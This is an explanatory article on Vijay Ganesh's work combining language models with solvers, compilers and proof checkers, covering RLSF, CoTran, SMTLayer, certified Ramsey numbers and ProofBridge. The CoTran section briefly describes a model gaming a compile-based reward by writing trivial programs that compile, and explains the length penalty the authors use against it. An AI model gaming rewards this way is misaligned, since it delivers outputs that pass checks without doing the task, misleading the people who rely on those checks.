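# Vijay Ganesh on combining large language models with symbolic solvers and verifiers

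## Ganesh's proposal: the model proposes and a symbolic tool checks

Vijay Ganesh is a professor of computer science at Georgia Tech who has mostly built solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. According to Georgia Tech's profile *Vijay Ganesh*, Ganesh worked at Stanford, MIT and the University of Waterloo before joining Georgia Tech in 2023, and is also associate director of its Institute for Data Engineering and Science. More recently, Ganesh has turned to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and can also write code and proofs.

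Ganesh proposes that an LLM produce a program, a proof or a molecule and that a symbolic tool check it. A symbolic tool is a program that applies explicit rules to formally defined input. The hope is that the two together will deserve a kind of trust that the LLM alone does not.

### What a symbolic tool can certify

Ganesh specialises in SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers do the same for formulas about numbers, strings, arrays and other data. Programs are full of such data, so engineers use SMT solvers to test software and look for security holes. Two other tools matter for mathematics: computer algebra systems (CAS), which manipulate mathematical expressions exactly, and proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a formal proof only if every step follows from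 their rules.

All of these tools are useful as checkers to the extent that they are sound, meaning that whatever the tool certifies is true of the formal object the user supplied. Someone still has to write a specification, a formal statement of what counts as a correct output, and soundness does not ensure that the specification is a good one. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, so a sound tool will certify that program.

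A small formula shows what checking involves:

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment satisfies the formula only if it makes at least one part of every clause true. Suppose a model proposes x true, y false, z false. The first clause holds because x is true, and the third because y is false. The second holds only if x is false or y is true, so the checker rejects the proposal and returns that clause as the reason. The model might then try making y true, which repairs the second clause but breaks the third. Making z true as well repairs the third, so every clause holds. The final assignment is a certificate, meaning evidence that a tool gives for its verdict. Anyone can confirm it in one pass through the formula, without trusting the model that guessed it.

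Now replace the third clause with a flat denial of y:

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y)

No assignment satisfies this formula, but a model that gives this answer can't support it with a single assignment, because a failed assignment rules out only itself. With two variables one could try all four possibilities, but with a hundred there are about 10³⁰. A proof can settle the question instead. If x is false, the first clause requires y to be true. If x is true, the second clause requires the same. So y must be true either way, but the third clause requires it to be false, which is a contradiction. Logicians call the step that merges the first two clauses into y "resolution", and the whole derivation a "refutation". A checker can verify a refutation line by line, again regardless of where it came from, although for some families of formulas even the shortest resolution refutation is astronomically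 long.

A verifier that finds a fault in a system typically returns a counterexample, a concrete case in which the system goes wrong. When verifiers find no fault, only some supply a proof that an independent program can check, as Ganesh, Seshia and Jha (2023) note in *Machine learning and logic*.

### Where the idea comes from

That paper, which Ganesh wrote with Sanjit Seshia and Somesh Jha and submitted in October 2022, is the fullest statement of the general view. The three argue that many algorithms that combine machine learning with logical reasoning have the same structure. A learner constructs a candidate, a reasoning engine verifies and corrects it, and the process repeats. They call this a "corrective feedback loop" and acknowledge that their description is informal.

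SAT solvers already used this pattern internally. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which the first formula above can illustrate. The solver starts with a guess, say that y is false. The first clause then forces x to be true and the second forces x to be false, so they conflict. The solver traces the conflict to its root cause, finds that the two clauses together imply y, and adds y to the formula as a new clause. The new clause blocks the four of the eight assignments in which y is false. With y true, the third clause forces z to be true, and the solver is done because x can take either value.

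I think the important thing here is the division of labour.

A bad guess slows the solver down but never makes its answer wrong, so the part that guesses doesn't have to be reliable. Ganesh and various collaborators have used this since 2016 by treating that part as a reinforcement learning agent, which earns a reward when its choices lead to useful new clauses. Ganesh still uses learning to speed up solvers. Georgia Tech's *Award-winning Software Tool Uses Innovative Approach* (2024) describes Z3-alpha, an SMT solver with machine-learned strategies that won several categories of that year's SMT competition.

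A closer predecessor of the LLM proposal is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method for generating programs. A learner searches for a program that fits the examples seen so far, and a verifier, which can be an SMT solver, checks the candidate against the specification. If the candidate fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to the examples before searching again. Ganesh's proposal is nearly the same method with an LLM as the learner.

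Ganesh and colleagues concede that CEGIS relies heavily on an efficient verifier that returns informative counterexamples. They say it falls short where verification is computationally demanding or where no high-quality formal specification exists. A better learner does not by itself solve either problem.

Some researchers have skipped the verifier and trained a network to give the verdict directly. NeuroSAT, for instance, takes a formula as a graph, passes messages between its variables and clauses, and predicts whether the formula has a solution. Ganesh and colleagues judge that such predictors scale poorly and transfer badly from one kind of formula to another. Their more basic objection is that a predictor with less than perfect accuracy is unsound or incomplete, so deciding whether a formula has a solution still requires a correction mechanism.

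Ganesh and colleagues discuss LLMs in only one paragraph, near the end of the paper. They credit LLMs with impressive feats but say the models "fail spectacularly" on many logical and mathematical tasks, and they ask whether solvers and provers could help.

Trust was an early motive, though at first in a somewhat different sense. Bardin, Jha and Ganesh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning*, reported on a 2022 seminar about how logic could help ensure the reliability and security of learned models, given how easily adversarial attacks break them. For LLMs, Ganesh now mostly advocates checking one output at a time, a far more modest goal than proving that a network behaves well on every input it might meet.

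### The claim about LLMs

In the abstract of a later talk, *Bridging Learning and Reasoning*, Ganesh describes the learned model as "a synthesizer that generates assignments/code/proofs/molecules/equations" and the reasoning engine as a verifier that feeds corrections back to it. Georgia Tech's *Vijay Ganesh Seminar* (2025) has the same abstract. Ganesh presents this pairing as one idea covering both directions of the research, which are using learning to help solvers and using solvers to help LLMs.

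How much trust a verifier's check justifies varies greatly across the items in that list. For an assignment or a formal proof, the check can settle everything the user asked. For a molecule, software can confirm that a string of symbols describes a chemically possible structure, but that does not show that the molecule does what a chemist wants.

Jana and Ganesh (2025) give the clearest argument for why LLMs need a symbolic tool to check their output in *Neuro-Symbolic Techniques for LLM-based Code Generation, Translation and Auto-Formalization*, a set of conference slides dated March 2025. Any reader understands the natural-language sentence "I am student" despite its small error, but a program with one wrong character in place of an opening brace does not compile. LLMs learn from text in which approximate results are often good enough, and then have to write in formal languages that require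 exactness.

Jana and Ganesh say that LLMs therefore make errors of syntax and meaning, call APIs that are unavailable or made up by analogy with real ones, and introduce "subtle bugs". The field has usually responded by building larger models with more data and computing power, which Jana and Ganesh call "not a sustainable solution". They ask instead whether detailed logical feedback during training could make a small model better than a large one trained without it.

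Some of this has dated because the slides compare small models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. This matters most for the complaint about syntax. The slides also include no argument that scaling must stop yielding improvements, only the observation that it takes more and more data and resources. But a checker would still be useful even if models improved a good deal. If a model makes a subtle mistake in one of every thousand programs, its user still can't tell which program has the mistake. A sound tool can provide that information when there is a specification to check against.

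Ganesh's direction does not appear to have changed since. In December 2025, Georgia Tech's *AI4Science Center Awards Inaugural Seed Grants* (2025) announced funding for Ganesh and the physicist Aishik Ghosh to combine "verified AI" with domain knowledge in theoretical physics. Halo's profile *Vijay Ganesh*, last updated in February 2026, still describes combining automated reasoning and machine learning as his newer line of work.

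Like Ganesh, Szeider (2026), in the tutorial *Neurosymbolic AI*, contrasts LLMs, which are fluent but unreliable at exact reasoning, with solvers, which are precise but rigid. Szeider adds that a solver needs a formal model of the problem before it can work, which is again the specification difficulty.

### Three places to put the tool

A symbolic tool can be built into a neural network, help train it, or check its answers. The guarantees differ a lot between these arrangements.

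The clearest example of a tool inside the network is SMTLayer, a neural network layer that consists of an SMT solver and a formula that the designer writes. The layer has no adjustable parameters of its own. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues, including Ganesh and Jha, present it in *Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2023).

Their example is adding two handwritten digits. The network takes pictures of a 4 and a 7 and outputs ten numbers, whose signs the layer converts to bits: 00100 for the 4 and 00111 for the 7. The formula defines the first five bits as a number a, the last five as a number b, and the answer as a + b. The solver fills in the answer, 01011, which is 11 in binary. The network is trained only on the pictures and the correct sum, without labels for the individual digits.

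The layers below the solver are difficult to train. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number would change the error. A tiny change in a number almost never flips its sign, so it almost never changes the solver's answer, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Some earlier systems, such as SATNet, replaced the solver with a smooth approximation to avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues keep the real solver and use it to find which input bits are inconsistent with the correct answer. The solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, and the layer sends a correction only to the bits in that core.

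Suppose the network misreads the 4 as a 5, or 00101. The correct sum is still 11, which is odd, but the network's two digits are now both odd, so their sum must be even. The core therefore consists of the last bit of each digit, and training pushes both bits to flip even though only one is wrong. From this single sum, the solver cannot distinguish a misread 4 next to a 7 from a 5 next to a misread 6, so the network has to learn which digit it misread from many other examples.

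Wang and colleagues tested the method on visual arithmetic, algebraic equations, a puzzle about liars, and Sudoku grids given as pictures. Networks with the solver layer needed less training data than conventional ones and coped better with certain changes in the kind of data. The test problems are small and self-contained, with rules that someone can write down in full. The solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the bits it receives, so if the trained network misreads the 4 as a 9, the layer will add correctly but return 16.

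Two later systems from Ganesh's group use the symbolic tool during training. CoTran translates programs between languages, and RLSF (reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback) trains an LLM on a symbolic tool's error reports. This training makes the model more likely to be right, but someone must still run the tool again to certify what the model produces afterwards.

The remaining arrangement is to run the symbolic tool again on the model's output. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, who works at Amazon, cites an Amazon product that uses automated reasoning to filter out hallucinations after a model has answered. This gives the user a verdict on that particular output, which training alone cannot provide. But a filter can only reject answers, so if the model never produces a correct one, the user gets none.

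A proof checker can also check the proof while the model is still writing it. Jana and Ganesh compare two ways of doing this. In the first, the model proposes one proof step at a time, and Lean checks each step and reports what remains to be proved. This is more reliable but slow, because the two programs have to exchange messages throughout. In the second, the model writes the whole proof at once, which takes less computing, but a single early mistake can spoil everything after it. Lean can check the finished proof in both cases, so an invalid proof should fail either way. The choice affects how often the system finds a proof and how much computing that takes.

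## Training a model on a symbolic tool's error reports

A tool that checks a model's answers can reject a bad program, but this doesn't improve the model that wrote it, which may well make the same mistake again. Ganesh's group designed RLSF to make the model learn from the rejection. *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024), which Ganesh co-authored, describes the method. It appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2025.

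Researchers usually teach a model a task by supervised fine-tuning. They give it many examples with reference answers and adjust it to make those answers more likely, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This works poorly for programs, because a program with a single wrong brace scores almost as well as a correct one. Training on whether the program compiles would make more sense, but a compiler provides no gradient. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the model's output.

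### From certificate to reward

A round of RLSF starts with a task, such as a pseudo-code description of a program. The model writes an answer, and the symbolic tool checks it and returns a certificate, which for a program might be a list of faulty lines. A short script converts the certificate into a score for each token of the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model to make high-scoring tokens more likely.

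PPO relies on a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in an answer. If the reward from some token onwards beats the prediction, the difference, or advantage, is positive and PPO makes that token more likely. If it falls short, PPO makes the token less likely. The answers came from the model as it was before the update, so they are a poor guide to a model that has changed a lot, and PPO therefore limits each change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the limit for whole answers, and for a single token it has the same form. The algorithm maximises the average of

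min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gave a semicolon a probability of 0.50. If the semicolon turned out well, PPO gains from raising that probability to 0.60 but gains nothing more from going higher until the model has written fresh answers.

PPO is also the classic algorithm for training chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model (another neural network) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and PPO trains the LLM on those predictions. Jana and Ganesh object that the reward model is an unsound black box, that it gives only one number for a whole answer, and that good preference data are hard to collect. A compiler needs no preference data and, barring bugs in the compiler, never accepts an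 invalid program. But it can't help with tasks like writing a tactful letter, which are the kind people use preference training for.

A pass/fail score from the compiler would be just as reliable, but much less detailed. If a forty-line program has a typo on line 12, a pass/fail reward gives the whole program 0, so the 39 correct lines are penalized along with the wrong one. The model can still learn that line 12 was at fault, but only by comparing many attempts. Jana and Ganesh make this criticism of DeepSeek-Prover, a theorem-proving model trained on Lean's pass/fail results.

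For C++, Jha and colleagues use the g++ compiler and a set of tests. If a program does not compile, every token on a faulty line gets 0 and every other token gets 1. If it compiles, every token gets 1 plus the fraction of tests passed, so passing 60% of the tests gives each token 1.6.

Under this rule, if a program has ten lines of equal length and an error on one of them, its tokens average 0.9. A program that compiles but fails every test averages 1, and one that passes every test averages 2. Fixing the last faulty line therefore raises the average by 0.1, while getting the tests to pass raises it by up to 1. Once a program compiles, all its tokens get the same score, so if it gives wrong answers, the score doesn't show where the mistake is.

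The compiler's line numbers are also less reliable than its finding that a program is invalid. It can correctly reject a program with a missing semicolon but report the error on the following line, so the zeros are assigned to the wrong tokens.

### What the experiments found

For the C++ task, Jha and colleagues used CodeGemma-2b, an older Google model with about two billion parameters. After supervised training alone, it scored 9.87% on tests of functional correctness. Adding a pass/fail reward raised this to 24.71%, and RLSF raised it to 41.30%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which Jana and Ganesh describe as a hundred times larger, scored 24.29%.

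They also tried the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to make 24. One solution for 3, 5, 6 and 8 is 3 × 8 = 24, then 6 − 5 = 1, then 24 × 1 = 24. A computer algebra system can check such a solution, and the training penalises the tokens where the solution goes wrong. The success rate of Meta's Llama2-7b rose from 1% to 26%, compared with 19% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4.

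The three chemistry tasks were generating a molecule from a description, predicting the product of a reaction, and working backwards from a product to its ingredients. The tool was RDKit, a chemistry program that can find errors in the string of symbols representing a molecule. For molecule generation, it also checked that the molecule contained the functional groups (characteristic clusters of atoms) specified in the description. If any were missing, the whole molecule lost reward, because the error couldn't be traced to a particular token.

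Jana and Ganesh report that, with Meta's Galactica-1.3b, RLSF raised the share of valid molecules by 58 percentage points over supervised training. The share that exactly matched the reference molecule rose by only 8 points. The model improved much more on validity, which RDKit can check, than on producing the molecule described. On the two reaction tasks, they report gains in exact matches of 19.4 and 33.7 points, and say that the small model beat GPT-4.

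### Whether the detail made the difference

The pass/fail baseline rewarded only compilation, while RLSF also rewarded passing tests. The increase from 24.71% to 41.30% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that token-level feedback beats a pass/fail score. A model rewarded only for compiling code would probably do worse on functional correctness even if token-level detail didn't help.

Later work suggests that this handicap can be large. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewards for DiffuCoder, a model that generates code by diffusion. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the model scored 7.3 when rewarded only for correct syntax and 14.9 when the reward was based on running the code. It scored slightly higher, 15.5, when the reward was based on a static checker, which looks for defects without running the code. So a tool's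 report can be a good training signal without any tests, as Ganesh would hope, if the tool checks for more than bad syntax.

The comparisons with larger models have a different weakness. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on these tasks, but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some of the small model's advantage would probably remain if it were trained with an ordinary reward, since CodeGemma-2b with the pass/fail reward already matched GPT-3.5.

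The small models did not always outperform larger ones. Stable-code-3b, another small model that the group trained with RLSF, stayed below GPT-3.5 on functional correctness, and Llama2-7b scored far below GPT-4 on the Game of 24. The project page for the conference version, *RLSF* (2025), still presents as a key finding that smaller models can "significantly outperform" closed models that are orders of magnitude larger.

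"Functional correctness" here also means only that the code passes tests, which doesn't guarantee that it is correct. A function that should return the absolute value of a number, but returns the number unchanged, will pass every test that uses positive inputs. Jha and colleagues say they do not claim any improvement in general reasoning. They show that several small models got better at the particular tasks they were trained on.

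### CoTran: translating between Java and Python

Ganesh's group had already trained a model on graded compiler feedback in an earlier system, *CoTran* (Jana, Jha and colleagues, 2023; published at ECAI 2024), which translates whole programs between Java and Python. They start from CodeT5-base, a model with about 220 million parameters, and give each translation one score instead of scoring each token.

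A translation scores 2 if it compiles. Otherwise it scores between 0 and 1, depending on how far into the program the first error comes. For example, if the first error in a 100-token translation is at token 90, the translation scores 90/101, or about 0.89.

A model could exploit this by always writing a trivial program that compiles. To prevent that, Jana and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the translation's length moves away from the reference's length. If the reference has 100 tokens, a 25-token program that compiles without errors gets a reward of only about 0.02. They also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point.

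The second part of the reward depends on what the program does, which is tested using symbolic execution. This technique runs a program on symbols instead of actual inputs and collects the conditions that lead down each path. If a branch runs only when x is greater than 10 and divisible by 7, a solver can find an input that reaches it, such as 14. A tool called Symflower generates Java tests this way. Those tests can't run on a Python translation, so a second model translates the Python back into Java, and both models earn a reward based on the fraction of tests that the round-trip program passes.

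The round trip can hide mistakes. In Java, dividing the integer 7 by 2 gives 3, while the same symbol in Python gives 3.5. If one model copies the division sign into Python and the other copies it back, the final Java program passes its tests even though the Python is wrong. For the evaluation, however, Jana and colleagues used separate tests that people had written. The table gives the percentage of 1,746 test programs whose translations passed these tests.

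| System | Java to Python | Python to Java |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-base, supervised training | 40.95 | 33.79 |
| PPOCoder, an earlier system with pass/fail compiler reward | 44.27 | 37.11 |
| CoTran without feedback | 44.52 | 40.41 |
| CoTran with compiler feedback | 49.83 | 45.93 |
| CoTran with compiler and test feedback | 53.89 | 48.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.06 | 21.65 |

The feedback seems to have helped in both directions, though by less than CoTran's total improvement over CodeT5-base. That total is 12.94 points for Java to Python and 14.89 for Python to Java, but 3.57 and 6.62 of those points come from a change in how CoTran splits code into tokens, not from feedback. The same change complicates the comparison with PPOCoder. Jana and colleagues credit CoTran's lead over PPOCoder to graded compiler feedback, but CoTran was already ahead before it received any feedback.

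In their later slides, Jana and Ganesh highlight CoTran's 27-point lead over GPT-3.5 in translating Python to Java as a case of a small model with symbolic feedback beating a large one without it. From Java to Python, CoTran trailed GPT-3.5 by 22 points. Jana and colleagues believe their training method would have raised GPT-3.5's score, but they could not use it because OpenAI's fine-tuning interface did not accept this kind of feedback.

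They are careful about what the tests establish. Testing can show that two programs differ, they note, but can't guarantee that they are equivalent.

### Checkable rewards since then

Training models on answers that a program can check is now routine. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a standard way to improve reasoning, and Li and colleagues say much the same of training on unit tests for code. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) lists the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi 1.5 among the successes of this approach.

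But most of this work uses the coarse kind of reward that RLSF was supposed to improve on. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then gives every token in an answer the same credit. If all the answers fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

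One remedy is to reward a program for the fraction of tests it passes, as RLSF does once a program compiles. Li and colleagues compared this with a reward that required passing every test, using three models and keeping everything else the same. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but by the end of training its success rate on a single attempt was 40.9%, against 40.6% for the all-tests reward. With Qwen3-4B, the pass-rate reward did worse, at 44.2% against 46.4%.

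Their explanation is that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that always answers "no" may pass half the tests, while a nearly correct program with one small bug may fail almost all of them. When no attempt in a group is fully correct, the updates from the partly successful ones tend to point in different directions and cancel out. If RLSF's lead over the compile-only baseline came mostly from the tests, a plain reward for passing all of them might have done about as well.

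Singh and colleagues studied giving separate credit to the parts of an answer in mathematics. Their main reward scores each stage of a solution by having the model continue from that point several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.5 points higher with this reward than with plain GRPO. But the extra continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. With equal amounts of generated text, the model scored 14.3 points lower with the detailed reward than with GRPO, and with equal training time it scored 7.8 points lower.

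This objection mostly doesn't apply to RLSF, because a compiler needs little computation to produce its error list. But detailed credit can do harm even when the computation it requires is ignored. In a separate comparison of theirs with equal numbers of updates, giving the detailed reward a large weight made the model 12.4 points worse than plain GRPO, although by their measure the reward still pointed in the right direction.

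*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) has the design closest to RLSF. It traces the errors found by a linter (a program that scans code for likely mistakes) to the responsible tokens and spreads test results evenly over the code. Training this way raised a small Qwen coding model's score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 46.0% to 65.3%, but a pass/fail reward would probably have raised it too.

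Methods that let the model read detailed feedback provide better evidence that such feedback helps. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model sees its failed attempt together with the runtime errors and failed tests, and trains on how its predictions change as a result. The model reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, against 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) also beat ordinary GRPO by training a model on written critiques of its answers, on tasks that included logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Those critiques came from a judge and lacked the guarantees of a compiler's feedback.

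These successes support Jana and Ganesh's claim that a single verdict wastes information. They don't show that RLSF's way of using that information works, because the models learned from the text of the feedback and not from a 0 or 1 attached to each token. Testing that would require training two copies of a model on the same compiler errors and test results, one with the feedback combined into a single score and the other with it spread over the tokens, which none of these experiments did.

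## Checking mathematics with Lean and computer algebra

In mathematics, a symbolic tool can sometimes certify the whole answer, which tests can't do for a program. Ganesh's group was producing such certificates well before it turned to LLMs, mainly with MathCheck, which pairs a SAT solver with a computer algebra system. *Applying Computer Algebra Systems with SAT Solvers to the Williamson Conjecture* (2018) traces MathCheck to a 2015 paper by Zulkoski, Ganesh and Czarnecki, who used it to improve the best known bounds in two graph theory conjectures.

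A SAT solver searches quickly but works only with true and false, while a computer algebra system contains a great deal of mathematics but searches slowly. Bright, Kotsireas and Ganesh (2019), in *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems*, show how to combine the two, using their work on the Williamson conjecture as an example. The conjecture was that for every n there are four symmetric n-by-n matrices of 1s and −1s, each with every row a shifted copy of the row above, whose squares add up to 4n times the identity matrix.

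It follows that the squares of the four row sums add up to 4n. For n = 5 the total must be 20, which rules out a matrix of all 1s, because its row sum is 5 and 5² is 25. The CAS runs many such tests on the solver's partial solutions. When a matrix fails, the solver gets a new clause that stops it from trying that matrix again. MathCheck confirmed that the conjecture first fails at n = 35 and found that it holds for every even n up to 70. An ordinary SAT solver had reached only 30, and the search space up to 70 is about 10²⁵ times larger.

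### Certificates for two Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(3,8) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees three mutual acquaintances or eight mutual strangers. McKay and Min found in 1992 that it is 28. Grinstead and Roberts had found in 1982 that R(3,9), the equivalent number for nine strangers, is 36. Both results depended on programs that listed graphs exhaustively, and nobody could independently check that the programs hadn't missed any graphs.

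*Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) recalls that some people similarly distrusted a SAT solver's verdict that a formula had no solution, until solvers began to output proofs that other programs could check. Ganesh and his co-authors used MathCheck to produce such proofs for both Ramsey numbers in the conference paper *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (Li, Duggan and colleagues, 2025).

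The formula has one variable for each pair of guests, or 378 variables for 28 guests. The variable is true if the two know each other. For every three guests, a clause requires at least one pair of strangers, and for every eight guests, a clause requires at least one pair of acquaintances. A solution would be a party of 28 with no three mutual acquaintances and no eight mutual strangers. For 27 guests, the solver found a solution in under five minutes, which proves that 27 guests are not enough. For 28, it has to prove that no solution exists.

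The 28 guests can be numbered in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways, so the solver would keep returning to the same party under different numberings. To prevent this, whenever the solver has decided who knows whom among the first few guests, the CAS looks for a renumbering that puts their table of acquaintances earlier in a fixed, dictionary-like order. If it finds one, it gives the solver a clause that rules out that table and any larger table built on it. The search still covers every party, because the solver can reach each one under its earliest numbering. Anyone can check the clause by applying the renumbering and confirming that the new table comes earlier.

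CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, had not solved the R(3,8) problem after seven days on its own, but took 18.5 hours with the computer algebra system. Li and colleagues then split the problems into parts and solved them in parallel.

| | R(3,8) = 28 | R(3,9) = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems | 41 | 2,486 |
| Size of the proofs | 5.8 GiB | 289 GiB |
| Processor time to solve | 5.5 hours | 194 hours |
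| Processor time to check | 6.2 hours | 132 hours |

A certificate lets people rely on a fairly simple checker instead of a complicated solver. It doesn't necessarily save computing, since checking the proof of R(3,8) took longer than finding it. One program goes through the solver's reasoning, a short script applies the renumberings, and a further check confirms that the subproblems cover every case. A bug in the solver or the CAS could produce a false result only if all three steps failed to catch it.

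Li and colleagues nevertheless say that they have not formally proved the Ramsey numbers, because nobody has formally verified that the formulas express the Ramsey problem. If the encoding for R(3,8) had mistakenly ruled out groups of seven strangers instead of eight, the formula would still have no solution, since R(3,7) is only 23, and the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The result for R(3,9) also depends on a hand-proved lemma from 1968, which reduces the question about 36 guests to one about 27 guests with exactly 80 pairs of acquaintances.

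### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The rules for a Ramsey formula fit on a few lines, so a careful reader can inspect them. Most theorems are written in prose, and translating them into a formal language takes more judgement. Auto-formalization attempts to automate this translation. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) presents the Ganesh group's system for translating both a theorem and its proof into Lean. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

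Part of their motivation is that reviewers miss mistakes that a proof checker would catch. In 1989, Kapranov and Voevodsky published a proof connecting two areas of mathematics, but Carlos Simpson did not disprove the result until 1998.

A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes the goal, meaning what remains to be proved. Jana and Ganesh give a small example that derives x = z from x = y and y = z. The first tactic uses x = y to turn the goal into y = z, and the second uses y = z to turn it into z = z. The last tactic finishes the proof because the two sides are identical.

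A translation is type-correct if Lean accepts the formal proof as a proof of the formal theorem beside it. It is semantically correct if the formal theorem says what the original theorem said. Suppose the original is "there are infinitely many primes", and a model translates it as follows:

```
theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p := ⟨2, Nat.prime_two⟩
```

This theorem states that for every number n there is a prime p, and the proof uses p = 2. Lean accepts the proof because it checks the formal statement and ignores the theorem's name. But the translation omits the requirement that p be larger than n, so the proof shows only that at least one prime exists.

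### How ProofBridge translates a proof

ProofBridge first looks for five existing Lean proofs that resemble the new English proof. To compare the two languages, Jana and colleagues trained an English encoder and a Lean encoder, each of which turns a theorem and its proof into a list of 512 numbers. The Lean encoder works from what remains to be proved after each tactic, so two proofs that proceed in the same way should get similar numbers even if they share few words.

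The training brings each prose proof close to its Lean counterpart and pushes it away from the others in the same batch. For prose proof i, it tries to increase

exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

where sᵢⱼ measures how similar prose proof i is to Lean proof j, and τ is 0.07. This works like the probability of picking the right Lean proof out of the batch. With two candidates, a right one with similarity 0.7 and a wrong one with 0.5, it comes to about 95%. The same training also runs in the other direction, from Lean to prose. On 3,895 new examples, the encoders ranked the right Lean proof first 52.8% of the time. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose encoder about 32 times larger, managed 46.8%.

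Jana and colleagues then fine-tuned Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, a small model for proving theorems in Lean, to translate prose into Lean with the five retrieved proofs in its prompt. Their training set has 38,951 pairs of theorems and proofs. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the set's prose proofs from the Lean ones, so the prose probably follows the formal argument more closely than a mathematician's would.

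When the trained model produces a translation, Lean checks it and an LLM judges whether the formal theorem matches the prose. If either check fails, the model tries to repair the translation, up to five times. This feedback is used only to revise the translation, whereas RLSF uses feedback to train the model. Lean's error reports are reliable, but the judgment about meaning is less so because it comes from another LLM.

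### How often the meaning survived

The test used 244 problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition and undergraduate mathematics. Each system had 32 attempts at each problem and got credit if any attempt passed. The table gives the percentage of problems each system passed.

| System | Type-correct | Semantically correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, no examples | 75.00 | 40.16 |
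| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, random examples | 93.85 | 31.56 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B, no examples | 79.51 | 43.03 |
| ProofBridge, retrieved proofs only at test time | 78.69 | 34.84 |
| ProofBridge, retrieved proofs in training too | 89.75 | 55.33 |
| ProofBridge with repair | 95.49 | 62.70 |

ProofBridge scored much higher on the test of meaning than a model from the same family with over forty times as many parameters. But on 80 of the 244 problems, Lean accepted at least one of ProofBridge's translations and none of the accepted ones passed that test.

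Adding five random examples to the base model's prompt raised type correctness by almost 19 points but lowered semantic correctness by almost 9. Jana and colleagues think that the examples taught the model Lean's syntax but led it to write theorems that didn't match the prose. Anyone who had checked only whether the theorems passed Lean's type checker would have seen the improvement and missed the decline.

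Training with the retrieved proofs added 20.49 points of semantic correctness over supplying them only at test time, and repair added another 7.37. Some of the gain from repair may come from extra tries, since each of the 32 attempts could include five repairs. The 31.14-point gain in the paper's abstract is measured against the base model with random examples. The gain is 22.54 points over the base model without examples, which scored higher on semantic correctness than the version with random examples.

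Generating 32 attempts is also more useful in an experiment than in practice, because the experimenters could check the attempts against a reference theorem, while a user with only the prose would have to pick one. With a single attempt, ProofBridge's output was type-correct on 32.79% of the problems and semantically correct on 16.39%.

### Why semantic correctness is hard to measure

No program can directly compare the meaning of an English sentence with that of a Lean theorem. Jana and colleagues therefore compare the model's theorem with a trusted Lean version of the same problem. They give Gemini-2.5-Pro up to five attempts to prove in Lean that each theorem implies the other. Lean checks the proof, so the result doesn't rely on the LLM's judgment that the two are equivalent.

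This is only as reliable as the reference theorems. miniF2F came out in 2021, and people were still finding errors and unprovable theorems in it in April 2025, according to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025). *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found prose problems with wrong answers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of miniF2F and four other Lean benchmarks, found mistranslated goals and contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. It also found statements whose meaning changed because they used natural numbers, for which Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0.

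Equivalence has a more basic problem. Two statements are logically equivalent if they are both true or both false, so any two proved theorems are equivalent. "There is a prime number" is equivalent in this sense to "there are infinitely many primes", and Lean would accept a proof of the equivalence that proved each statement separately. An unrestricted equivalence test would pass every type-correct translation of a true theorem, however unfaithful.

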